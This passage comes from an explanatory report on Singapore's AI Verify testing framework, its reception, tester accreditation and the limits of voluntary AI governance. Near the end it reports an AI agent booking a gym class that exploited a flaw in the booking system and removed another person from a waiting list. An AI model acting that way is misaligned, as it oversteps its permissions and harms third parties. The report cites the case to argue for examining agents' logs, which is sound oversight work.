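A good argument for this order is that a law requiring a fairness test has to say which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable, and AI Verify's developers have not settled either question. But a government may wait a long time for agreement, and in the meantime voluntary tests reach only the companies that choose to run them. Wong did not say how serious a harm must be to justify a law, so her answer gives little help in predicting which AI uses Singapore will regulate next.

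Her approach also leaves existing law in force. When asked in the July 2024 interview how PDPC ensured companies followed its guidelines on personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, Wong replied that the guidelines were PDPC's interpretation of the law, "so they are for compliance". A company could therefore complete every AI Verify check and still break the Personal Data Protection Act.

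PDPC extended this approach to generative AI in July 2026, three months after Wong became commissioner. Lee (2026), in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, reported that PDPC wanted companies to notify people specifically about AI instead of relying on a broad privacy notice. Chng (2026), in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules*, described the result as a duty to notify consumers when companies use their data to train or improve generative AI, but without detailed rules.

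In a July 2026 interview, Wong said that businesses "are looking for guidance and certainty" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator*). In another, published in August, she said her officials try not to be "too prescriptive", so that companies with fewer resources can adapt the guidance to what they can manage (DPEX Network, 2026, *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI*). These two demands are hard to meet together, because flexible guidance is easier for a small company to follow but leaves it less sure that it has done enough.

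The August interview also covered AI agents, which carry out tasks and make decisions for a user. IMDA's voluntary guidance on agents, issued in January 2026, asks companies to limit the risks in advance and keep people accountable. Testing can make harm from an agent less likely, but it can't determine who is liable when harm occurs. Wong said legal experts were now considering whether existing private law could settle that, and that a first discussion paper had raised many questions.

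## How was AI Verify received, and how have its critics been answered?

Most of the early praise for AI Verify came from companies that had worked on it. Outside writers have also been broadly favourable, though they doubt whether enough companies will use it, whether other countries will recognise it and whether voluntary measures are enough. They mostly pass over another weakness, which is that companies test themselves. The AI Verify Foundation's main response to that problem came in October 2026, when it accredited five outside testing firms.

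### Praise from the companies involved

Three companies praised the launch in iTnews Asia's *Singapore's AI verification framework welcomed by industry*. Piyush Gupta, chief executive of DBS Bank, said regulators had "ambitiously moved beyond high-level principles and guidelines". Eric Conrad of AWS was happy that the company had contributed. The ministry listed both companies among the ten that had tested the toolkit or given feedback, and DBS had helped to develop some of the approaches behind it.

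The third company, Temasek, was not on the list. Its deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, expected the toolkit to help companies put ideas about responsible AI into practice. But Temasek is Singapore's state investor and owns Aicadium, which later became a premier member of the foundation.

The praise in 2023 came from a similar group. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Microsoft president Brad Smith applauded the government's leadership, and IBM wrote that its AI governance platform supported the framework.

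These companies knew the tool better than most outsiders did, so their approval is some evidence in its favor. But companies rarely list their complaints in a launch announcement. Singapore Airlines' later account that the toolkit could not handle its chatbot is more informative than any of these quotes.

### What outside writers praise and doubt

Outside writers mostly like AI Verify for turning general principles into tests and records that a company can show to others. The Future of Privacy Forum thought it well placed to meet the growing demand for trustworthy AI. *AI Verify Foundation*, an article by the Singapore non-profit Tech for Good Institute, added that the results help companies find and fix gaps. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) called Singapore an early mover and were "tempted to say" that the toolkit performs an audit.

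In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, published in August 2026, Lim, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, gives AI Verify a larger role. Lim describes three layers of AI governance in Singapore: existing laws, narrow new laws for urgent harms, and tools such as AI Verify that help companies show how they tested their systems. Lim argues that together these layers can serve some of the functions of a general AI law.

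The doubts vary more. The forum raised practical ones, saying IMDA would have to show that the tests were sound, worked on newer and larger models, and didn't expose a company's secrets. Perhaps most important, in the forum's view, AI Verify had to stay relevant to foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. The institute pointed out that AI Verify could not yet test generative AI and did not guarantee that a system was free of risk or bias, both of which IMDA had already said.

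Allen and colleagues question Singapore's voluntary approach as a whole, not AI Verify in particular. They also cite a comparison of how six jurisdictions govern generative AI, in which Singapore did well on testing models but had significant gaps in protecting users' rights and control. A better testing tool would not close those gaps, because a test report doesn't give a rejected job applicant any way to challenge the decision.

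Lim also doubts that other countries will recognise the tests, arguing that "assurance is worth little if no one else honours it". If neighbouring countries each demand their own audit, a test done in Singapore becomes one more cost. Lim suggests watching a Southeast Asian digital trade agreement, due to be signed in late 2026, which could help if its final text covers AI testing.

IMDA has so far answered critics mainly with mappings between AI Verify and other frameworks. These can reduce duplicate paperwork, but they don't oblige a foreign regulator to accept an AI Verify report.

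### How many companies use it?

The AI Verify Foundation has grown quickly. It says it had 60 members at launch in June 2023 and more than 120 a year later. Wong put membership at just over 80 in October 2023 and more than 200 in July 2025.

Companies join the AI Verify Foundation for many reasons, so the number of members does not show how many use the toolkit. Some members sell testing services and may never run the toolkit on a system of their own. One of these, the British firm Advai, says in the foundation's *What our general members say* that it joined to support better testing frameworks, transparency and trust in AI. Most members do not work on the code either. Early on, when the foundation already had more than 60 members, the toolkit's public repository had only 14 active contributors.

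Better measures would be the number of tests completed, reports published, and systems changed because of a test. There seems to be no public count of any of these for AI Verify. The foundation's page of users for the original tool lists five companies. Two of them, X0PA.AI and Singapore Airlines, described changes they made.

The closest thing to a count comes from the AI Assurance Sandbox, which grew out of the 2025 pilot with outside testers. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The figure matches the pilot's 17 organisations plus 13 newer cases. In one newer case, Changi General Hospital and the testing firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses. In another, a Thai banking group's technology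 arm and the testing firm Vulcan tested a chatbot in Thai, English and a mix of the two.

These 30 tests show that companies are willing to let outsiders examine real products. But they are not AI Verify reports, since the testers also drew on other guidance and tested generative AI and AI agents, which the original toolkit cannot test.

### Companies test themselves

A company that runs its own tests and sets its own thresholds has an obvious interest in the outcome, and customers cannot easily check its report.

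The Future of Privacy Forum saw an advantage in this arrangement because the company's code and data stay in-house. This matters to a bank that cannot give customer records to outsiders. But this confidentiality does not protect the reader of the report.

Aicadium argued for outside testing as early as June 2023, when it called third-party test laboratories an essential part of the AI industry and planned to develop such a service itself. Companies that wanted an outside tester then had trouble knowing whom to hire. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, reported the foundation's view that nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm and that technical testers were in short supply. Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* reports a speech in which Josephine Teo put the question as "who can I trust as a tester?"

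Teo's answer, announced on 18 May 2026, was the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The foundation runs it and charges no fees. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a description from before the first accreditations, lists what it examines:

- **Technical skill:** whether the firm can carry out the tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on large language models.
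- **Good standing:** the firm's track record and its commitment to doing business in Singapore.
- **Finances:** whether the firm can stay in business.
- **Operations:** whether it is ready to take on the work and has the capacity.
- **Business scope:** whether its actual abilities match its claims.

On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All except PwC appear as testers in the Sandbox's 13 newer cases, so the foundation had already seen most of them at work.

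Accreditation lasts one year, after which a firm must apply again so that the foundation can check that its skills have kept up and apply any new standards. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that Ng stressed that accreditation covers specific kinds of testing. For instance, a firm accredited to test chatbots for false statements might not be qualified to test whether an AI agent stays within its permissions.

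The programme is an improvement for companies looking for a tester, but it only partly solves the problem of self-testing. Companies can still test themselves because the programme doesn't require them to hire an accredited firm. The published criteria also don't mention conflicts of interest, although a tester that depends on a client for repeat business may be reluctant to report bad results.

The programme also has a gap in scope, because the foundation described it as being for firms that test generative AI applications. A bank with an ordinary credit-scoring model, the kind of system the original toolkit was built for, may therefore find no tester accredited to assess it.

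The programme also does not set the thresholds that AI Verify lacks. If a tester finds that a hospital chatbot gives a wrong dose in two answers out of 100, the tester can explain how serious that is, but the hospital still decides whether to use the chatbot. The foundation leaves "risk acceptance" to the organisation that hires the tester.

Singapore's early plans for AI Verify went further than this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA hoped AI Verify would help create a local testing community of developers, technology providers, researchers, and advisory firms specialising in testing and "certification support". Four years later, Singapore has testers with formal recognition, but the programme does not lead to a certificate for the AI systems they test.

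### Industry helps to run the foundation

AWS and Dell joined the original seven premier members in 2024, and AWS promised to contribute testing algorithms. A company that helps steer AI Verify and sells AI systems could favour tests its own products pass easily, or give low priority to tests that might embarrass it. Neither the forum nor Allen and colleagues report that any member has done so.

Supporters have two good replies. The first is Teo's argument that the government could not do the work alone and needed the private sector's expertise, which the IBM and Microsoft packages in the toolkit support. The second is that the code is public. Salesforce, another premier member, expected this openness to "create a level playing field for all". Outside researchers can inspect a fairness test and publish any flaw in it, but this helps less with tests that the members never chose to build.

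The government also keeps a large share of control. Allen and colleagues write that IMDA still plays a leading role in the foundation, although they expect industry to become more active over time. They think IMDA's dual role in developing and regulating the industry has probably helped it build consensus. That role also means the government's control is not quite independent.

Accreditation makes the question more pressing, because the foundation now judges firms as well as writing tests. For example, it has accredited Resaro, whose co-chief executive, April Chin, had earlier called the firm "a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation" in a statement quoted by TechNode Global. Resaro may well deserve accreditation, since it has tested real applications in the Sandbox. The foundation calls its accreditation process independent, but in describing the programme it does not say who makes the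 decisions or what happens when a member applies. It could easily answer the objection by publishing those rules.

### Nobody has to use it

AI Verify is voluntary, so companies that don't use it break no rule. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) say that voluntary guidance in general can explain a practice in more detail than a law does, but carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. Allen and colleagues suggest that Singapore might need more enforceable rules as generative AI spreads, because it brings new risks such as misinformation.

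Lim offers the fullest reply, arguing that Singapore can rely on voluntary testing because it enforces its other laws and can pass new ones quickly. In 2024, Parliament took about five weeks to pass the law against deepfakes of election candidates. In July 2025, the central bank imposed penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions. Regulators can also learn from voluntary tests before they decide what to require.

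The speed of the deepfake law is good evidence that Singapore can act when a harm is visible, but weaker evidence that it can act when a harm is hard to see. Voters can spot a fake video of a candidate, while a loan applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn why. A fairness test is most useful in such cases, but the lender can choose not to run one.

Lim also expects that voluntary frameworks could become requirements in practice, as government buyers, insurers and business customers start to ask for them. This is plausible, since suppliers that want a contract will usually provide the documents a buyer asks for. But Lim does not cite any tender or insurance policy that requires an AI Verify report. A buyer that required one would also have to decide which results to accept, because AI Verify does not define acceptable results.

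### A good report is not proof of safety

Readers can easily miss IMDA's disclaimer that a tested system may still be unsafe or biased. The Tech for Good Institute correctly reports that AI Verify does not define ethical standards, but it says in the preceding paragraph that the framework sets "comprehensive standards" for AI ethics. Lim calls "proof" the scarce commodity of the AI era, but that is a strong word for a report that a company can write about itself.

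Accreditation could add to the confusion. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) correctly applies "certify" to the firms, but a hurried customer might assume that an accredited firm's client has a certified product. Accreditation concerns a firm's competence at testing, and the foundation says explicitly that it does not guarantee or certify that an AI system is safe.

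Even a competent test covers only the risks that the tester and client agreed on, at one point in time. The foundation warns that a test may miss new risks, later changes to the system, and problems that appear when a company connects the system to other software. Some risks also cannot be covered by any test that a Singapore company runs on its own product. Lim gives the example of a cyberattack launched from abroad with the help of an AI model, where there may be no local company to do the testing.

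AI agents make it harder still to judge a system by its results. On the day it announced the five firms, IMDA released the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, a voluntary guide. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). The guide has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

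The logs matter because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place. Under the new guide, a tester also checks which tools the agent used, what information it opened, and whether it stayed within its permissions.
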